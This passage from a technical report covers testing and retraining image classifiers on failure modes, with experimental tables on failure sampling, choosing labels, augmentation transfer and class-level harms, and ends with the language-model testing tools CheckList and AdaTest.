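5. The developers add the failures to the original training pictures, retrain the network, and start again with the new network.

The error table can guide the sampler in step 1. Among settings with a natural order, the sampler varies those with the largest weights most, starting with the first car's sideways position, followed by brightness and contrast. For the other columns, it repeats combinations that are common among the failures, such as a bridge with a Tesla, a Mercedes and a Mazda. The researchers generated more pictures of this scene with different brightness and contrast.

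The experiment started with 1,500 training pictures. In the main comparison, each of four methods for choosing settings was used to generate 1,500 failures, half for retraining and half for testing. The baseline was ordinary augmentation, which applied random crops, flips and blur to half of the original pictures. Every network in this table was tested on the same mixture of failures from the four methods.

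| Training data added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 failures from random settings | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures from evenly spread settings (Halton) | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 failures from a search that moves towards failing settings | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 750 failures from random settings, kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
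| 250 failures found with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Adding failures to the training data improved the network more than ordinary augmentation did. But the failures also contained new combinations of cars and roads, while ordinary augmentation only altered existing pictures. Showing that failures are better than other new pictures would have required a network trained on 750 new pictures chosen regardless of whether the original network failed on them.

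The search that moves towards failing settings improved precision but raised recall by only about 2 points. Evenly spread settings did best overall, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the pictures. Finding each failure took an average of 92 seconds with evenly spread settings, compared with 30 seconds with random settings.

Random failures may have worked just as well as the 250 from the error table, although the last row suggests that the table achieves the same improvement with a third of the pictures. In another experiment in the same paper, adding about 250 failures from random settings gave a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 92.2%, while adding 750 gave 80.0% and 91.5%. The error table may still save time, because using it produced about three times as many failures per attempt as random settings did.

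The researchers also ran the loop repeatedly. Finding failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the longer searches as informal evidence that the network was becoming more reliable, but the search times show only that failures became rarer among scenes the generator can produce.

### Choosing which photographs to label

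Developers of a real system may have thousands of unlabelled photographs and only enough money to label a few hundred. HUDD, the method that groups failures by their heatmaps, also helps to choose among them. Fahmy and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Collect a large set of new pictures without labels.
2. Calculate a heatmap for each one, and find the known failure with the most similar heatmap. The new picture belongs to that failure's group.
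3. For each group, select the closest pictures, up to about 30% of the number of failures in the group.
4. Ask engineers to label the selected pictures.
5. Copy pictures at random within the smaller groups until every group is as large as the biggest one.
6. Add all of these to the original training pictures and continue training the existing network.

The limit in step 3 is necessary because every new picture has a nearest failure, even if the network would classify the picture correctly. Without the copying in step 5, rare failure modes would have too little influence on training.

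For traffic signs, HUDD selected 704 of 9,775 new photographs for labelling. Fahmy and colleagues compared it with two simpler plans, in which engineers label the same number of randomly chosen photographs and keep either all of them or only those the network got wrong. The table gives the average accuracy after retraining over ten runs of the experiment.

| Task | Pictures labelled | Before retraining | Random, failures only | Random, all | HUDD |
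|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 1,615 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Open or closed eyes | 160 | 88.0% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Head position | 481 | 44.1% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 68.1% |
| Points on a face | 502 | 45.0% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 258 | 84.1% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Traffic signs | 704 | 81.7% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

HUDD did best on all six tasks, but selecting pictures at random produced most of the same improvement. For traffic signs, accuracy rose by 11.4 points with HUDD and 11.1 with random pictures. HUDD's largest advantage was 2.1 points, on the task of telling whether eyes were open or closed. HUDD formed its groups from failures in the same test set used to measure these accuracies, so its advantage on new pictures could be smaller.

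The new pictures may not explain the whole improvement either. For head position, a random sample of 481 pictures contained only 13 failures on average, yet retraining with copies of those 13 raised accuracy from 44.1% to 66.7%. The extra training may have helped by itself, since all the networks started from the existing parameters. The comparison did not include a network trained longer on only the original pictures, so the separate effects are unknown.

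The 13 failures also conflict with an assumption behind HUDD's selection, that the network fails about as often on the new pictures as on the test set. For head position, it failed on 56% of the test pictures but less than 3% of the random sample. For gaze direction, it failed on 4% of the test pictures but nearly 10% of the sample. A developer can check this assumption by labelling a small random sample before deciding how many pictures to select.

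### Generating pictures of a failure mode

If a developer can describe a failure mode in words, a text-to-image model can generate pictures that match it. *SafeFix* (2025) presents a procedure that starts with the attributes for which an image classifier often fails, generates pictures with those attributes, and checks them. The developer adds the pictures that pass to the original training set and retrains the classifier.

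The paper compares this procedure with less targeted ones. In one, the prompt is only "A photo of" and the class name. In another, a program selects the attributes with the highest error rates and writes prompts from them. The tests concern attributes of the picture, not transformations with a parameter range such as rotation, so they would not show whether generated pictures improve a robustness score for rotation.

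*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) identifies two common problems with prompting an image generator with only a class name. The name may have several meanings, so "crane" could produce a bird when the classifier needs building machinery. The generator's visual style may also differ from that of the photographs the classifier will receive. The paper addresses these problems by giving the generator a real training picture of the class together with the name. For dark signs, that picture could be one of the photographs on which the network failed.

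Generated pictures can also make a classifier worse. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) summarises earlier findings that generated pictures often contain flaws and differ as a group from real photographs, so using them indiscriminately can reduce accuracy on new pictures. A realistic appearance doesn't solve this, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) investigates why modern text-to-image models are unreliable sources of training data.

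According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey of image generators and their uses, the main issue with generated training images is whether they add the variation the classifier is missing without adding wrong labels. TADA, one method the survey covers, picks training examples that a network learns slowly and generates new images for those. TADA needs no description of a failure mode, but it may also pick examples that are slow to learn because their labels are wrong.

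A developer can test whether the description itself helps by training two networks, one with 1,000 generated pictures of dark, tilted signs and the other with 1,000 generated pictures of signs in general. If both improve equally on real photographs of dark, tilted signs, the description made no difference.

### How many pictures to add

Dreossi and colleagues varied the number of failures in each round of their loop. The table gives precision and recall on failures they found in that round but kept out of training. The percentages in the first column are relative to the 1,500 original pictures.

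| Failures added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6%, 79.8% | 59.2%, 84.1% | 53.1%, 70.2% |
| 8% | 76.3%, 87.1% | 71.6%, 86.1% | 75.8%, 88.6% |
| 17% | 82.0%, 92.2% | 72.9%, 86.3% | 87.9%, 94.7% |
| 35% | 82.3%, 91.1% | 75.7%, 87.6% | 77.0%, 84.8% |
| 50% | 80.0%, 91.5% | 82.2%, 91.9% | 79.0%, 91.7% |

Every proportion helped, but the best one changed from round to round. In the first round, 17% did about as well as 35%. In the second, 50% was clearly best, and in the third, 17% was. A developer should therefore try several proportions rather than copy one, and compare them on pictures not used in training.

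The proportion of failures in the new training set matters because failures are much rarer in use. Random settings led to a failure in about 1% of pictures, but after the developers add 750 failures to 1,500 original pictures, failures make up a third of the data. The network might then learn to favour answers that suit the unusual scenes in the added pictures. Dreossi and colleagues kept all the original pictures in the training set to limit such effects, as did Fahmy and colleagues.

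When developers have paid for labels, it is usually better to retrain on the inputs the network got right as well as the ones it got wrong. In five of six tasks in the HUDD experiments, retraining on all the randomly chosen pictures gave higher accuracy than retraining on only the failures among them, although some of the differences were tiny.

### Making sure the labels are right

A false failure inflates the measured failure rate in testing, but it does more damage in training, where it teaches the network a wrong answer. Most of the valid house-number images in Riccio and Tonella's study no longer matched their original labels, so adding them all to the training data with those labels would have added more wrong labels than right ones.

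How to assure the labels depends on where the pictures come from:

| Source of the new pictures | Where the label comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed photographs | the original photograph | the parameter range is too wide |
| Scenes drawn by a simulator | the simulator's settings | the label rule leaves out some cases |
| Pictures from a text-to-image model | the prompt | the picture does not match the prompt |
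| New photographs | people | cost and human error |

A simulator always provides the angle of an eye, but the label can still be unsuitable. The gaze network, for example, had no label for an eye looking straight ahead, so the engineers would have to add one before adding pictures of such eyes to the training data.

When a text-to-image model generates the new training pictures, people should inspect a sample before training. Mozumder and colleagues reached a rate of 82.3% for driving scenes that matched their prompts. At that rate, about 177 of 1,000 new pictures would not show what the prompt asked for. Some of those might still have the right label, because a sign that is less dark than requested is still the same sign.

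Software can remove some of the bad pictures, but the developer shouldn't use the tested network to decide which labels are correct. The pictures are meant to make that network fail, so it would reject many good examples and keep those it already classifies correctly.

### When to collect real photographs

Transformations and simulators can supply training images with little manual labelling. A simulator can produce hundreds of labelled pictures in a few hours, according to Fahmy and colleagues, while people have to label real photographs by hand. If rotation itself causes a network to fail on rotated signs, random augmentation or worst-of-10 is the obvious first step.

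Real photographs are better than simulated images when nobody knows what causes a failure, or when the simulator can't reproduce the cause. The eye simulator had no setting for narrow, almond-shaped eyes, so engineers could not use it to generate more pictures of them. The head simulator needed a separate face model for each person, and these models were so expensive to make that the training set contained only six.

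Even a rough description of the failure mode reduces the number of photographs a developer has to label. In the earlier example, the failure rate was 5% for all signs and 15% for signs that fit the description. To find 250 failures, the developer would have to label about 1,700 photographs that fit the description, instead of 5,000 photographs of all signs.

The developer can also combine the two approaches by photographing a few hundred signs at dusk and applying small random rotations to the photographs during training. The photographs include the blur and uneven light that a simple darkening formula leaves out, and the rotations add angles that the camera did not record. The developer should keep some of the new photographs out of training and use them for testing, because Wang and colleagues point out that a retrained network may simply have memorised the failures it was trained on.

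## Does retraining remove the failure mode, and what else does it change?

A retrained network usually fails less often on the kind of picture that its developers added. The weakness may be gone, or the network may have learnt only to pass the test, and developers can't find out which by running the same test again. Retraining also changes the network's answers on pictures unrelated to the failure mode, and accuracy can fall on some classes even when the average improves.

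### Testing the repair

Suppose the developers of network A want to fix its errors on dark signs that lean to the right. They take daylight photographs, rotate them by up to 15° to the right, darken them by subtracting the same amount from every pixel value, and retrain the network on the results. These invented failure rates come from four tests, none of which uses a sign from the training data:

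| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same rotations, same darkening | 22% | 4% |
| Rotations of 15° to 20°, same darkening | 30% | 17% |
| Same rotations, darkened by multiplying the pixel values | 22% | 15% |
| Real photographs of tilted signs at dusk | 20% | 18% |

The improvement on new signs shows that the network did not merely memorise its training photographs. The steeper angles are outside the trained range, though people must still be able to read the signs, so they test whether the network learnt about tilt in general. Multiplying the pixel values is a related transformation that the developers left out of training. The dusk photographs also contain blur and uneven light.

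Dividing the improvement on a left-out test by the improvement on the trained one gives the share that carried over. Here the trained test improved by 18 points and the test at steeper angles by 13, so 72% carried over. Only 39% carried over to the other darkening formula and 11% to real photographs. This network has mostly learnt one way of darkening a picture, so the developers should photograph signs at dusk instead.

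They also need to avoid using the left-out tests to make any decisions. If they retrain ten networks and keep the one that does best on the dusk photographs, they need new dusk photographs to measure its failure rate.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted ImageNet pictures. The networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

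Each network did better on the distortion it was trained on than people who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. On other distortions, the training helped in a few cases and hurt in others.

The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random number, within fixed limits, to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing when tested on the other.

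Training on a wider variety of distortions did not make the networks accurate on noise left out of their training. The researchers trained two more networks, one on every distortion except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each reached high accuracy on the eight distortions it was trained on. On the noise left out of its training, each network's accuracy was about 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

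The two noise tests differed in more than the noise, because the researchers always converted the picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better on some distortions they had not seen, but they had also trained for twice as long. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the extra training explains most of that improvement.

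### When the gains do carry over

Training on one transformation can help with another if the two have similar effects. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training included. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot. The training program overlaid several transformed copies of a picture, and overlapping shifted copies look like a blur.

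To measure similarity, the researchers used the last hidden layer of a separate network, trained with only the usual augmentation. This layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers h(x). They described a transformation t by the average change it makes to that list:

F(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)] over a sample of pictures

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

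distance = smallest value of |F(a) − F(c)|

where a is any of 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation method, and F(c) is the average over many random versions of the corruption.

They used the smallest distance rather than the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained it.

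Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so a smaller distance usually meant fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much from picture to picture.

This creates a problem for benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. Researchers usually remove the benchmark's own corruptions from the training data, but they may leave in others with nearly the same effect. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that are far from those in ImageNet-C by a related measure. They set the strengths so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error on both, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new benchmark. The table shows how much four augmentation methods reduced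 these errors, in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, which resembles the noise in ImageNet-C. AugMix blends many common transformations, so at least one is more likely to resemble a new corruption.

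Even the smaller gains depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten corruptions, the errors for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new benchmark, so it is not simply harder.

The two kinds of noise that Geirhos and colleagues used look alike to people, but training on one did not help with the other. Testers therefore can't tell from a transformation's appearance or name whether it differs enough from the training data to serve as a held-out test. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the transformations into training, validation and test sets, as developers do with photographs.

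It is less clear whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones in photographs. According to Mintun and colleagues, two earlier studies disagreed. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the artificial and real corruptions are similar, and that the studies may have disagreed because they compared different pairs of corruptions, but they did not test this explanation. For signs at dusk, the developers could measure how similar darkened photographs are to real dusk photographs before deciding which to train on.

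### A different filling for the corners

A detail that nobody meant to test can limit a repair. Networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotated pictures with black corners did worse when reflections filled the corners instead. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, first after one random transformation and then after every transformation in the grid.

| Corners in training | Random, black | Random, reflected | Grid, black | Grid, reflected |
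|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotations in training | 60.8% | 66.4% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Black | 91.1% | 87.7% | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Reflected | 88.4% | 91.1% | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Either, at random | 91.0% | 91.3% | 57.0% | 52.6% |

A network trained on black corners had a grid result 19 points lower when reflections filled the corners instead. The network had still learnt much about rotation, as training raised its grid result with reflected corners by 35 points, about two-thirds of the 52-point gain with black ones. About the same proportion of the gain carried over for networks trained on reflected corners.

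The average failure rate rose only from 9% to 12% when the corners changed from black to reflected, so it barely revealed the problem. A developer who checks a repair should therefore repeat both the random draws and the search for each picture's worst transformation.

### Large pretrained models

Large modern models are trained on so many images that it is hard to find a transformation missing from their training data. *LAION-C* (2025) presents evidence that the corruptions in ImageNet-C already occur in web-scraped datasets such as LAION-400M. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a model trained on such data can handle an unfamiliar distortion. The paper proposes a replacement benchmark with six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web.

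*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions and gives the same likely reason, that the training data contain them. Noise, blur and snow affected the models more. In contrast, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found six large models from OpenAI and Meta generally not robust to nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues measured how far an edit moves a picture's embedding, which can change a good deal before the model's answer does. But they also found that the edits reduced accuracy in tasks that use the embeddings. They report that further training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

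*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) is the most direct update to Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. It describes fine-tuning ViT-B/16, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on either blurred or noisy pictures. Training on one family of corruptions neither helped nor harmed performance on other families, and accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed.

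On new blurred pictures, the blur-trained networks improved most in top-1 accuracy and least in top-10 accuracy. The same was true for noise. The original model often ranked the correct label fairly high already, and the extra training moved it to the top. That may also be why the training had so little effect elsewhere.

These results come from one model, which was pretrained on far fewer pictures than web-scale models. Wider tests are uncommon. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review of methods for making such models more robust, concludes that researchers test them against too narrow a range of attacks. It recommends adding tests with noise, spatial distortion and pictures from different sources.

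### Accuracy on untouched pictures

Retraining a network to fix a failure mode can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, random augmentation reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 76.0% to 66.0%, but worst-of-10 training avoided this loss.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, identified conditions under which this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Suppose that rotating a picture within the range never changes the probability of any label. Then, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function, the network that does best on the worst rotations also does best on the original pictures, because the best answer is the same for every rotated version of a picture.

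When training data is limited, as it is in practice, retraining has mixed effects on ordinary accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy on unmodified house numbers from 95.5% to 96.0%. House numbers are often tilted in the original photographs, so training on rotated ones also helps on the ordinary test. On CIFAR-10, where objects are usually upright, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.8%.

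### Classes that get worse

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which enlarges a random part of each training picture to full size. Allowing smaller crops, down to 8% of the picture, made ResNet-50 networks more accurate on ImageNet as a whole. But their accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Each figure is an average over 20 networks.

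The researchers tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had got worse. At 99% confidence, 2.6% had. If cropping made no difference to any class, chance would produce at most about 1%, so some of those 26 classes probably did get worse. At 95% confidence the share was 4.5%, which chance alone could produce.

The harm can also carry over to new tasks. Developers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train only a new final layer for their own task. When Balestriero and colleagues did this for a collection of plant and animal photographs, cropping during pretraining reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

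*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains how cropping can make a network less accurate on some classes. A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The training data also contains pictures labelled "wheel", so the network is trained on two labels for nearly the same picture. If it learns to predict "car" for these pictures, the crops from car pictures cause it to misclassify real pictures of wheels.

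The same problem could occur with traffic signs. A crop of the right half of a speed-limit sign shows a 0 inside part of a red ring, whether the limit is 30, 50 or 80. A network trained on such crops may become biased towards the most common limit in the data.

Part of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, or fit two classes equally well, but have only one label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer labels that include every correct answer. For the 50 classes that had lost the most accuracy, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. "Barn spider", which had been the most striking example of harm, did best with the strongest cropping under the newer labels.

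Some losses remained. With the newer labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original ones. The researchers sorted the confusions among the worst-affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
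| Two names for nearly the same thing | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake. Confusions between unrelated objects are the most worrying, because the network makes them only after strong cropping.

Balestriero and colleagues tried to help the classes that cropping harmed by no longer cropping them, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car" in the example, and cropped those less severely. The table compares the results.

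| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes predicted too often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

When the affected classes were no longer cropped in training, their accuracy fell another 11 points, because cropped cars still looked like wheels and the network no longer saw varied pictures of wheels. Reducing the cropping of just the overpredicted classes recovered almost half of what mild cropping of all classes would have recovered, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The researchers chose those classes using the same validation pictures on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new pictures.

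*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same problem in methods that blend two training pictures into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method that limits how much augmentation widens the accuracy gap between classes, and tests it on five datasets. The gap can also narrow because accuracy on the best classes falls, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement.

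Kirichenko and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of harm by training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class. For each class, the comparison should count the pictures of that class that each network misses and the pictures of other classes that it wrongly assigns to that class. The wrongly assigned pictures show which class's augmentation needs to change.

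### A penalty for unequal outputs

Some remedies need no new photographs. One is to add a penalty during training whenever the network gives different outputs for an original picture and its transformed copy. The program then minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + λ · R

where L is the ordinary loss and R measures the difference between the two outputs. In this formula f(x) stands for the scores that the network gives to all the labels, not only its top choice. A simple version of R is the squared distance between the scores:

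R = |f(x) − f(T(x; c))|²

If a network gives two labels scores of 4 and 1 for the upright sign and 3 and 2 for the rotated one, R is (4 − 3)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The top label is the same for both pictures, so the property holds, but the penalty still pushes the scores together. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The ordinary loss has to stay in the formula, because a network that gave every picture the same scores would have a penalty of zero.

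The program can choose c at random or use the worst of several draws. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods. They measured the difference between outputs with the KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The "grid" columns use the same 775 rotations and shifts as before.

| Training | House numbers, untouched | House numbers, grid | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid |
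|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random augmentation | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random transformations with penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

Random transformations with the penalty did slightly better on the grid than worst-of-10 without it and needed much less computation, so the penalty is a good choice when training time is short. Adding it to worst-of-10 gave the best grid results in the table, but lowered accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures by 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid result on the test pictures, which slightly overstates the penalty's benefit, though they found that a wide range of values worked.

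R does not use the correct label, so a developer could also calculate it on unlabelled photographs. But, like augmentation, it needs a range that preserves the label. These results are averages over all classes, so they can't show whether the penalty harms some classes.

### Voting over transformed copies

A developer can also keep the network unchanged and use its most common answer over several transformed copies of a picture, as Engstrom and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. The table shows their networks' accuracy without and with this voting, which used copies rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%.

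| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% → 80.4% | 2.8% → 7.9% | 76.0% → 73.2% | 31.4% → 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% → 92.7% | 58.9% → 69.7% | 66.0% → 72.4% | 32.9% → 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% → 93.4% | 69.2% → 77.3% | 76.1% → 74.9% | 52.8% → 56.5% |

Voting helps most when the network classifies most of the copies correctly. With three copies, two possible labels and independent errors, a network that is right 90% of the time produces a correct majority 97% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time does so only 35% of the time. The standard CIFAR-10 network often misclassifies rotated pictures, so voting on rotated copies made it much less accurate on upright ones. On handwritten digits, voting even lowered the standard network's grid result, from 26.0% to 18.8%.

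The copies can also fall outside the trained range. If a picture already leans by 30°, rotating it another 15° brings it to 45°. This may explain why voting added more for CIFAR-10 networks trained on up to 40° of rotation (15 points with random augmentation) than for those trained on up to 30° of rotation (11 points).

Voting suits a developer who can't retrain the network, for example because another company runs it, and who can wait for several answers. The developer should first check that voting doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Voting helps only with variation that the copies contain, so voting over rotated copies of a dark sign doesn't address errors caused by darkness, because every copy is still dark.

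### Architectures with built-in invariance

A designer can also build an invariance into the network's structure. One method applies each of the network's filters, which detect small patterns in a picture, at several angles. If the network then combines the responses regardless of angle, turning the picture by one of those angles leaves the result unchanged. Another method, the spatial transformer, adds a part that estimates how the picture has been transformed and applies a correction before classification.

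Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, whose filters cover 90° turns and mirror images but offer no guarantee at angles in between, such as 15°. Trained without rotated pictures, it had a grid accuracy of only 16.9% on CIFAR-10 and 25.1% on house numbers. A spatial transformer reached a higher 36.7% on house numbers but still failed on most of them.

Adding random rotations to the training raised G-ResNet44's grid results to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on house numbers. The ordinary network reached 58.3% and 82.6% with the same kind of augmentation. With the penalty and random transformations, the ordinary network did better than G-ResNet44, reaching 73.5% and 90.7%. But G-ResNet44 was still 93.1% accurate on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures, more than any ordinary network in the comparison.

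A built-in invariance therefore suits a property best when it holds exactly, for every class and every transformation in the design. Microscope images often have no natural upright position, so they may meet this condition for 90° rotations. Traffic signs don't meet it for mirroring, because a network with exact mirror invariance couldn't tell "keep left" from "keep right". For a limited range of rotations, such as 15° in either direction, a penalty or worst-of-10 training is easier to fit to the declared property, and the developers can change the range later without redesigning the network.

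## Does the method work for language models and for tasks with no known answer?

The testing cycle also applies to language models, which are networks that read and write text, but two of its steps become harder. Text is harder to alter in a controlled way than a photograph, which a tester can rotate by exactly 15°, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. For some tasks, such as forecasting an event in 2028, nobody can supply the correct label even for the original input.

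### Edits instead of angles

A tester transforms a text by editing it, for example by changing a name, rewording a sentence, adding a typing error or inserting "not". It is hard to set a numerical limit on the strength of an edit, because one typing error in the key word can make a question unreadable, while five errors elsewhere may do no harm. The tester therefore has to check how each edit affects the meaning. The table gives examples for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

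| Edit | Expected label | A case where the expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | same | "Our room looked like Versailles" becomes "Our room looked like Chernobyl" |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | same | "The team looked united" becomes "The team looked untied" |
| Replace a word with a synonym | same | "The hotel was inexpensive" becomes "The hotel was cheap" |
| Insert "not" | opposite | "The aircraft is private" is neutral with or without "not" |

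Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the type of output. The synonym rule suits a system that picks one of three sentiment labels better than one that scores sentiment on a fine scale. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) presents the rule as reasonable for sentiment labels. For scores, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a review's positivity score.

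### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses many simple sentences whose correct label is obvious.
- An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged.
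- A *directional test* makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make it more positive.

Minimum functionality tests need correct labels, which a template can supply. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the tester lists "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first gap, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third. The program then generates 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of which should be classified as negative. Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

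The table shows some of the failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues measured in November 2019 for three commercial services and RoBERTa, a research model they trained on movie reviews.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise or criticism | minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Change a place name | invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
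| Swap two neighbouring letters | invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Add an insult | directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |

Some of these problems did not show up in ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa correctly classified 93.9% of the movie-review test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 30.2% of sentences built from a template that put a neutral remark between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

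These figures are failure rates for particular templates, not for the messages a service receives. Sentences from one template also resemble each other, so a 100% failure rate may reflect a single construction that the service can't handle.

Templates are good for finding the causes of failures, because the tester can change what fills one gap and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model gave the wrong name 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman and 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man.

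The researchers also asked 18 people to test a model for two hours. Those without help found an average of 2.2 failures they considered worth fixing, those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the list, which told people what to test.

### AdaTest

CheckList still depends on a person to think of each template. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used the language model GPT-3 for this part of the work. Their tool, AdaTest, combines testing and repair:

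1. The tester starts a topic with a few tests, such as neutral statements about immigration that the model should not label as negative.
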